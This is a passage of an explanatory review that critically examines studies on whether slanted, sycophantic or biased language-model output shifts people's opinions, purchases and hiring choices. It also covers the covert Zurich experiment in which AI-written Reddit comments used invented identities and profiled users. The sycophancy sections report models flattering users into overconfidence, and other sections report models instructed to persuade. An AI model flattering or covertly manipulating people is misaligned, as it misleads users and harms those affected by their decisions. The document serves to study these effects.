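*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) combined an audit of model-written summaries with an experiment on readers. News coverage of this work reported that chatbots changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases and that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary, but both figures need correcting.

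For the audit, the researchers had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted the framing as changed if the two labels differed. In one review, a customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o mini labelled this review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative.

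These are the shares of summaries with changed framing:

| Model | Reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% |

The 12 results average 26.42%, the figure in the published paper. An earlier version from July 2025, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86% because it covered only the first four models. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen and Gemma after a peer reviewer asked about them.

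UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5% as the figure for reviews alone, but the average for reviews is 22.4%. The press office may have rounded the overall figure loosely or used Gemma's result, which is exactly 26.5%.

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched the class of the customers' own star ratings 92% of the time. It would label a review and a faithful summary differently about 15% of the time if its errors on the two were unrelated. The errors are probably related, since both texts describe the same product, so the share of false alarms should be lower. But three of the six models scored only about 15% on reviews, so human readers should have checked a sample.

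The first version of the paper had no human participants. After a reviewer objected, Alessa and colleagues added an experiment with summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. UC San Diego reports that 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews.

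The difference is 32 percentage points. The published abstract and press release both call this "32% more likely", but 84 is about 62% more than 52. The price people were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%.

It is also unclear what the 84% measures. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, and only one had a summary with a positive shift. If so, 52% is close to chance, and 84% shows which product people preferred, not how many would have bought one.

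The number of participants matters too. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which measures how far two sets of counts differ from what chance would produce. With one answer from each of 70 people, these percentages would give about 8. The reported value implies roughly 690 choices, about ten per person, and the test treats them as if 690 different people had made them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the more exact shares as 83.7% and 52.3%. If each participant read only one kind of text, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 25 to 38 percentage points if each person's choices were unrelated, and from 11 to 52 if each person always answered the same way. The effect is very probably real, but its size is less certain than the test suggests.

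The control group also differed from the treatment group in more than framing. The reviews in the audit averaged about 2,200 tokens (the word pieces that models process), or well over a thousand words, so a summary differs from its source in length and style too. A control group that read faithful summaries by the same model would have isolated the effect of framing.

Another reviewer criticised the study for not including human-written summaries, without which nobody can tell whether people would distort the reviews as much. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not feasible. Despite the missing comparison, Live Science reported that AI summaries sold more than human-written ones.

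The 32-point effect applies to summaries that turned a neutral or negative review positive. The first version of the paper gives the direction of the changes for four models, and only about 3.9% of their summaries changed reviews in this way. If the other summaries had no effect, the average effect across all review summaries would be 0.039 × 32, or about 1.2 points.

But other shifts in sentiment probably matter too. In total, 8.2% of the review summaries were more positive than their source and 11.8% were less positive, mostly because a positive review became neutral. If each shift moved purchases by 32 points in its own direction, the average effect would be (0.082 − 0.118) × 32, or about −1.2 points, so the summaries would slightly reduce sales. However, *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) found that people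 respond more strongly to positive than to negative reframing, so positive shifts may affect purchases more. If negative shifts had half the effect of positive ones, the average would be about +0.7 points.

On these assumptions, the average effect is between about −1 and +1 point, a small fraction of the 32 points in the headlines. Summaries can still do harm when the average effect is near zero. If every shift had the full effect, summaries would change about 6 purchases in 100, some towards a product and some away from it, and a seller whose good reviews were summarized as neutral would lose customers.

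The estimate depends heavily on the direction of the shifts, which sources disagree about. Quan concludes in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI review summaries systematically inflate sentiment. If they do so on shopping sites, the average effect there could be well above 1 point. The models in the audit were also mostly small, and all are well behind those in use in late 2026.

A researcher could avoid these assumptions by testing a random sample of summaries. But detecting a difference of 1.2 points would take about 27,000 choices in each group, which helps explain why researchers prefer extreme examples.

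### Consent and debriefing

Studies of biased output often have to withhold information, because people who know that a chatbot is slanted will read it differently. Researchers usually ask for consent to a study of a broader topic, such as online information, and explain the full purpose afterwards. In this debriefing, they tell participants which text was slanted or false, give them accurate information, and let them withdraw their data. A correction doesn't always undo a false belief, so researchers should ask about the belief again before participants leave.

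To measure whether a slanted answer still influences participants after a month, researchers have to delay debriefing, because correcting participants sooner would interfere with the measurement. The delay leaves participants misled in the meantime, which is easier to defend when the study uses a fictional ballot measure than when it uses a real one just before the vote.

In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers did not get users' consent or debrief them promptly. They used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams 'unethical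 experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, a separate bot scanned users' profiles for personal information to use in tailoring the arguments.

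The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators informed the users on 26 April 2025. In their message, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so.

The secrecy had a scientific advantage, because users were debating views they had chosen to post and could not adjust their answers to a study they didn't know about. But it meant that nobody could refuse to take part, including people who discussed painful experiences with an invented victim. The researchers also couldn't debrief everyone individually, since many people read a forum without posting.

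The university at first stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then told the outlet it was investigating and that the results would not be published. This undercut the researchers' defence, because unpublished results can do little for the public.

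The objections are more about how the researchers ran the experiment than about what they wanted to know. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment unethical but still argue for experiments that are open and treat people properly. Researchers could, for example, recruit consenting adults to a private forum, tell them that some accounts may be artificial, and randomly assign which participants encounter a biased one. Participants would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the measured effect might be smaller, but they could leave at any time and the researchers could debrief all of them.

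## Measuring whether slanted or flattering output changes opinions

Researchers have run randomised experiments on whether a model changes people's opinions when it finishes their sentences, discusses a policy with them, summarises events for them or agrees with them. Most found that opinions moved in the direction of the output. The larger shifts come from models that researchers instructed to take a side or to agree with the user. The evidence that models change opinions in their released form is much weaker, and some of it comes from comparisons that can't separate the effect of a model's slant from the effect of talking to a chatbot.

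### Writing with a model

Email programs and word processors now offer to complete people's sentences, so a model can supply opinions along with the words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) started this line of experiments with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that argued it is good, and others with one that argued it is bad. Participants then answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistants shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they reported in the survey.

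Giving two groups assistants with opposite slants is a good way to isolate the effect of slant. If simply having an assistant made people more positive about technology, it would do so in both groups, and the difference between them would not change.

Four of the five researchers later worked on a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. As this group typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could insert by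 pressing the tab key. A third group wrote without autocomplete but first read a list of the model's arguments. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to hide what the study was about.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the position its suggestions favored than people who wrote unaided. For example, a gap of about that size would result if half the group moved one point and the rest did not move.

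Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not decide between three of psychologists' explanations for why writing down an argument might make people believe it. One is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable when their words and beliefs conflict, so they adjust the belief to match what they wrote. Another is self-perception, in which people work out what they think partly from what they have written. The third is biased scanning, in which the suggested arguments occupy people's attention while they write, so fewer arguments for the other side come to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) fits biased scanning best. In that study, people writing with an opinionated assistant shifted from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the model's suggestions.

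The group that read the list helps test whether writing matters. If the arguments alone changed people's minds, reading them should have worked as well as writing with them, but the list had a weaker effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because people read the list once, beforehand, while the suggestions kept appearing as people were deciding what to say. A stricter control group would see the same arguments beside the text box at the same moments but be unable to insert them.

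About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. The model's text can therefore influence people who don't insert it, though some may have put its arguments into their own words. The researchers did not randomly assign who accepted suggestions, so this result is less certain than the main one. However, the people who refused every suggestion probably included many who disagreed with the suggestions, which should have made a shift harder to find.

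In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, long enough for many to forget their exact answers. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Opinions moved towards the suggestions, but not in the control group.

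Most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, called this influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Researchers therefore can't find out whether a writing assistant influences people by asking its users, because a user who now favours standardised tests can't know what they would have written unaided. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

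The first experiment had no group with a balanced assistant, so the half-point shift is the difference between having a biased assistant and having none. The weaker effect of the list, and the assistants with opposite slants in the 2023 experiment, make it unlikely that having an assistant at all explains the shift. But the researchers chose the slant in both studies, so it would take an audit to measure how far the autocomplete in ordinary email programs leans.

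### Talking with a slanted model

In a conversation, people choose what to ask and can object to the answers, which might make them harder to influence. Fisher and colleagues tested this with their liberal, conservative and neutral versions of GPT-3.5. Each of the 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, talked to just one version across two tasks, one about opinions and one about spending.

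The opinion task used four topics that few Americans know well. Liberals usually support two of them, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act (a law against wildlife trafficking). Conservatives usually support the other two, acting alone in foreign policy and covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve). Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

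On the liberal topics, members of both parties had about four times the odds of shifting towards the conservative side with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 50% of the people using the neutral chatbot shifted by at least a certain amount, about 80% of those using the conservative chatbot would. But the neutral chatbot moved people in the liberal direction on these topics, so even a conservative chatbot that changed no one's views would have differed from it. The ratio therefore overstates how far people moved from their original views.

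On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved towards its view, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one moved away from their party's usual position. Republicans who talked to the conservative chatbot showed no clear extra shift, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

It is less surprising that participants crossed party lines on such topics than it would be on abortion. About 81% of them opened by asking what the topic was, and people who have to ask what the Lacey Act is have no settled opinion on it. The task therefore shows mainly that a slanted chatbot can influence how people form an opinion, and is weaker evidence of how easily it can reverse an established one.

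In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and made a final version. Democrats with the conservative chatbot moved about 8.4% of the budget towards conservative priorities, cutting education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7 and giving the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved the same amount towards liberal priorities, mostly by taking 6.6 points from public safety.

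These figures compare people's final budgets with their first ones, so they include any changes that neutral feedback would also have caused. The Democrats' changes differed statistically significantly from those made with the neutral chatbot for education and veterans, and the Republicans' did for education and public safety. The city was imaginary, so the choices had no consequences for participants. Nearly half of them asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, compared with about 6% in the opinion task, so many were following advice they had requested.

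Fisher and colleagues also examined what made the slanted chatbots persuasive. All three versions used much the same techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, but they framed the budget differently. The conservative version stressed the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed equity and vulnerable residents. Just over half of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbot influenced these people less than the others. This is weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't protect people from it, because the groups were small and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't.

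Framing alone can shift policy preferences, though perhaps not everyone's. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4 Turbo. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. On average, preferences moved in the direction of the framing. However, a third of conservatives hardened their original positions after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured increases.

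Some people harden their position after any discussion, so this result, which Wise and colleagues call a backfire effect, would be evidence of backfire only if more people hardened after talking to an opposing chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits (35%) to connection errors, unfinished surveys and conversations of fewer than six exchanges. Uneven dropout could have exaggerated the chatbots' influence.

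### Reading an apparently neutral answer

Few people knowingly talk to a chatbot instructed to take a side. More often they ask an ordinary question and get an answer that seems neutral. When studies measure how much the default bias in such answers influences people, the result depends heavily on the control group.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, ran an early experiment of this kind with 935 registered US voters, when Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. 695 of them discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to favour anyone, but all three leaned towards Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation. Their average for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage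 points.

The growth in the lead looks large because of how the researchers counted votes. Someone who split the points 50–50 counted as undecided, and someone who gave Biden 51 counted as a Biden voter, so a one-point shift could add a vote. About 24% of the undecided participants moved to Biden. On average, his existing supporters stayed at about 93 points for him, and Trump's supporters went from 8.1 points for Biden to 10.6.

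The other 240 participants, the control group, wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without talking to a model. The three models raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points relative to this group, so thinking about politics can't be the only cause of the shift. But no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't show that slant caused it.

Comparing the three models doesn't settle the question. GPT-4 leaned least towards Biden and had the largest measured effect overall, while Llama 3 leaned most and had the smallest, though chance could easily explain the difference in effect. Among undecided voters the order was reversed, with Llama 3 having the largest effect and GPT-4 no clear effect. Potter and colleagues say they don't know which features of the conversations mattered.

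Aldahoul and colleagues, who compared models with American voters and politicians in a May 2025 paper, also tested persuasion, and their results show how much a control group can matter. In the first version of the paper, about 1,500 people answered four policy questions. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned each person either to talk first to a model with a strong measured lean on that topic or to answer straight away. People who talked to a model gave the answer it favoured 5 percentage points more often. They also spent a median of 225 seconds on the question, compared with 16 for the others, and again nobody talked to a neutral chatbot.

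A later version of the paper reports a new preregistered experiment with 1,523 people and newer models, such as Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each person gave an opinion on four proposals, one each about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked models that had given strongly liberal or strongly conservative answers in their audit. They told some of these models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. They also included a condition with no chatbot and one with a neutral chatbot that presented both sides.

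Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 percentage points. Instructing models to argue for their side added 10.6 points. Results with the neutral chatbot didn't differ measurably from results with no chatbot. The average effect across the natural and instructed models was 3.5 points, which Aldahoul and colleagues describe as larger than that of typical campaign advertising. But this average depends on how many people the researchers assigned to each kind of model, and only the instructed models had a detectable effect.

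A result of "no detectable effect" is only useful if the study could have detected an effect. Aldahoul and colleagues report the uncertainty as odds ratios. Converted to percentage points at the rate their other results imply, the 95% interval for the natural models is roughly −1.7 to +1.4 points. The smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful was about 4 points on the same scale. The experiment is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the 5 points in the first version, but it could easily have missed an effect of 1 point.

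The second experiment differed from the first in several ways, including newer models and a stricter comparison, so it is unclear why the results differ. The first compared people who had talked to a model with people who hadn't, so any effect of the conversation on their answers could count as persuasion. The second compared people who talked to liberal-leaning models with people who talked to conservative-leaning ones. This cancels out any shift that both kinds produce, so the second result deserves more weight.

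The null result has two possible explanations. A model that takes a side when it must answer "support" or "oppose" may give a balanced account in a three-minute conversation, in which case participants saw little slant. Or the conversations were slanted, and participants ignored the slant. Scoring the transcripts for slant would help show which explanation is correct, and an experiment on default bias should score the text that participants read.

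The strongest evidence that default bias shifts opinions comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate.

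Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

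The difference for the liberal version is 0.21 rather than 0.20 because of rounding. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Researchers often judge the size of an effect by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d. For the default summaries, d is 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who read the default summaries were more liberal than the average Wikipedia reader, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

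Wikipedia is a realistic comparison, because many people would otherwise read it, but it isn't neutral. If its articles leaned slightly conservative, a balanced summary would also seem to push readers to the left. The texts may also differ in style and clarity. The instructed versions help here because the same model wrote them. Readers of the default summaries ended up closer to readers of the liberal version than to readers of the conservative one, which suggests that GPT-4o's ordinary account of these events leans left.

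The evidence that the default summaries changed opinions is also weaker than the overall result suggests. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was none. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but an effect can't be zero in every group and positive overall. By contrast, the liberal version moved opinions in all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

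The studies of default bias are compatible with each other if the effect is small. People who read about an unfamiliar strike may have fewer opinions to defend than people who discuss gun control. A shift of 0.1 on a five-point scale would also be easy to miss in an experiment that records only "support" or "oppose". The studies don't support the idea that ordinary answers have the same influence as instructed ones.

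Party loyalty may also limit the effect. In the newer experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people changed their opinions less when a model argued against their own party, but the researchers had predicted no difference and treat the finding as needing replication. Fisher and colleagues found that people clearly shifted toward the other party's views, but on topics they barely knew.

### Being agreed with

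Even without a political slant, a sycophantic model can leave people more confident in what they already thought. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer or it just seems that way to them. A chatbot is likely to agree that films are getting longer, but it is also likely to agree with a user who asks whether they are getting shorter.

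Such agreement misleads people when they treat it as evidence. Suppose a user is 60% sure that films are getting longer. An honest adviser would agree 80% of the time if the user is right and 30% of the time if the user is wrong. Hearing the adviser agree should then raise the user's confidence to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%.

A fully sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user whether or not films are getting longer, so its agreement is not evidence, and the user's confidence should stay at 60%. A user who mistakes the chatbot for an honest adviser will still go to 80%.

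False confidence in a personal dispute can affect other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people judge their own part in a conflict. In the first two, according to PsyPost, participants read about a dispute in which they were supposedly in the wrong, then read a reply that either flattered or challenged them. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

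The 2025 preprint of the same title gives detailed results for two of the experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour (0.22 to 0.75). In the other, 804 people read about an invented dispute, and the effects were two to three times as large. These readers had only a short description and the chatbot's reply to go on, whereas people discussing their own conflict knew much more about it than they told the chatbot.

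The preprint reports the first result as a 25% increase in participants' sense of being in the right, but that percentage depends on where the rating scale begins. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the increase would be about 33%. The difference in points would be the same on both scales.

The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may partly explain why users became less willing to make amends, but the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and did not vary it separately. They did vary the tone, and Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told Fortune that a more neutral delivery of the same content "made no difference". Making a chatbot sound less gushing without changing what it says would therefore probably not remove the effect.

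The control group in these experiments talked to a chatbot that pushed back, so the 1.03 points are the difference between the effects of agreement and disagreement. That difference could come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them less so, or both. Adding a chatbot that listened without taking a position would help separate these effects. Participants also reported only what they were willing to do. A researcher could instead ask them to write a message to the other person and have independent judges check whether it contains an apology.

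Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Participants first said, for example, how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one without special instructions, according to Tech Policy Press. The third chatbot provides a middle comparison, which the experiments on personal disputes lack. As the paper's title indicates, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

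An experiment designed to detect a fixed slant would miss this effect. Suppose 100 supporters of gun control start at +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and 100 opponents start at −1. After talking to a chatbot that agrees with everyone, the supporters are at +1.5 and the opponents at −1.5. The average is zero before and after, so a test for movement to the left or right shows no change, although every participant has become more extreme.

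To detect whether opinions have become more extreme, researchers have to ask for them beforehand and count movement in the direction of each person's original view as positive. If two groups with opposing views each move half a point further toward their own side, both then show a shift of +0.5. Researchers still need a control group, because answers vary a little from one occasion to the next. Someone who happens to give an unusually extreme answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second time, even without any influence. Without a control group, this tendency could hide a real increase in extremity.

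Researchers studying slant, by contrast, need to keep sycophancy out of their experiments. In the newer experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants did not tell the model their position before the conversation, and the researchers decided in advance which side each instructed model would argue for. A model that simply repeated its users' views could not have produced the 10.6-point difference.

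Users tend to prefer models that flatter them. In both experiments in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. People like to think of themselves as decent and fair, and sycophantic replies support that view without suggesting any need to change. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that validation made sycophantic chatbots enjoyable, and they describe users as blind to the sycophancy, according to PsyPost. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to remove a trait that training on human ratings already encourages.

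### Comparing the effects

The experiments used different scales, so the table also gives each effect as a share of its scale's full range. For questions with only two answers, it gives the change in the share of people choosing one of them.

| Experiment | Compared with | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Writing unaided | Nearly 0.5 of a point, 5-point scale | About 12% |
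| Conservative chatbot, Democrats' budgets (Fisher and colleagues) | Their own first budget | 8.4 points of the budget | 8% |
| Models told to argue a side (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Similar models behaving naturally | 10.6 percentage points | 11% |
| Models behaving naturally (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Models with the opposite lean, also behaving naturally | −0.2 percentage points | 0% |
| Liberal history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia | 0.21 points, 5-point scale | 5% |
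| Default history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia | 0.10 points, 5-point scale | 2.5% |
| Discussing the candidates (Potter and colleagues) | Writing down one's thoughts | 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100 | About 2% |
| Sycophancy, feeling in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | Chatbot that pushed back | 1.03 points, 7-point scale | 17% |
| Sycophancy, making amends (Cheng and colleagues) | Chatbot that pushed back | −0.49 points, 7-point scale | 8% |

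Models that were not instructed to take a side all shifted opinions by less than 3% of the scale, while instructed models shifted them by 5% to 17%. The ranking within each group is less informative because the comparisons differ. Sycophancy had the largest effect, on how much people felt they were in the right, partly because the control group heard the opposite message, whereas the history summaries were compared with an encyclopedia. People's opinions about their own quarrels may also be easier to change than their opinions about taxes.

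All the effects in the table come from answers people gave in the same session, soon after writing, reading or talking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task but did not measure them again weeks after it. In an experiment with models told to persuade, the effects were weaker but still evident a month later, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

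Opinion changes caused by slanted or flattering answers might fade faster than those caused by deliberate persuasion, since the user hasn't heard a sustained argument. But people return to the same assistant many times, and a small shift renewed in each conversation could last longer than a large one that happens once. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to a slanted, sycophantic or neutral assistant for several weeks and ask for their opinions again some time after they stop using it.

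## Measuring whether biased advice changes decisions in hiring and medicine

Recruiters and doctors who use AI must accept or override the applicant or diagnosis it recommends, whereas people whose opinions shift after talking to a chatbot may never act on them. Many medical decisions also have a right answer, unlike opinions about covenant marriage, so researchers can give people good and bad advice and count how often they follow each kind.

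Researchers need to count how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because people who accept the same share of advice overall can differ in accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two doctors each accept 80 of them. The first accepts 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and the second accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. If overriding wrong advice always leads to the right diagnosis, the first doctor diagnoses 92 patients correctly and the second only 68.

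Hiring seldom has a single right answer, so researchers ask participants to choose between equally qualified applicants. If participants consistently prefer one group, qualifications can't be the reason.

### Choosing between equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 jobs, eight well paid, such as construction manager, and eight low paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Names and club memberships indicated that two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated the work histories of these four as about equally good. The fifth applicant was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him.

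Participants therefore had to choose three of the four good applicants, taking both from one group and one from the other. For each of the 1,526 decisions, the researchers recorded which group got two places.

Each participant worked first without advice and then three times with recommendations that the researchers had simulated but presented as coming from an AI. Neutral advice recommended one applicant from each group, and severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured White applicants as often as three real language models did when the researchers had them rank CVs. A reversed version favoured the other group equally often.

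These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

| Advice | Advice favouring White applicants | Participants favouring White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

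Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants favoured each group about half the time. With severely biased advice, they favoured the recommended group in about 90% of decisions, whichever group it was. The recommended group got less than 90% of the interviews, because applicants from the other group still had a 1/2 chance of an interview when they weren't favoured. Under severe bias towards White applicants, a non-White applicant's chance of an interview fell from about 75% without advice to 55% (0.90 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 1), while a White applicant's rose from about 75% to 95%.

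Participants' choices were almost exactly as biased as the moderate advice but less biased than the severe advice. This could happen even if they were equally sceptical of both, because overrides of mixed advice partly cancel out, whereas every override of advice that always favours one group moves the result in the same direction. The effects of moderate bias are also less certain. Across both kinds of job, all eight comparisons of severely biased advice with neutral or no advice were statistically significant, but only five of the eight for moderately biased advice were.

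The qualified applicants were equally good and the system never recommended the unqualified one, so following the advice never meant choosing a weaker applicant. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would do so because of a biased recommendation. The participants came from an online panel and were not all recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices.

After the task, participants rated how important the advice had been to them. Those who called it unimportant had still changed their choices, by an average of only 4% when severely biased advice followed common stereotypes, recommending White applicants for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, but by 49% when the bias was reversed. People may recognise and discount a familiar prejudice but miss one they don't expect. The analysis was exploratory, so a study designed to test this explanation is still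 needed.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. This is a sorting task that measures how quickly people link, for example, White faces with high status, and some employers use it in bias training. People who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern involved the type of job and the order of the tasks, not the kind of advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people more resistant to biased advice.

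Wilson and colleagues found that people followed biased advice in both directions, but another experiment suggests that advice has more influence when it agrees with existing stereotypes. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), participants chose character traits for strangers from photographs of their faces. Without advice, they tended to give men stereotypically male traits and women stereotypically female ones. In an experiment with 191 people, advice that fitted the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that contradicted them reversed it. But participants took on 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice and only 29% of the bias in the opposite advice. The difference arose because they were less willing to accept typically female traits for men.

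### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

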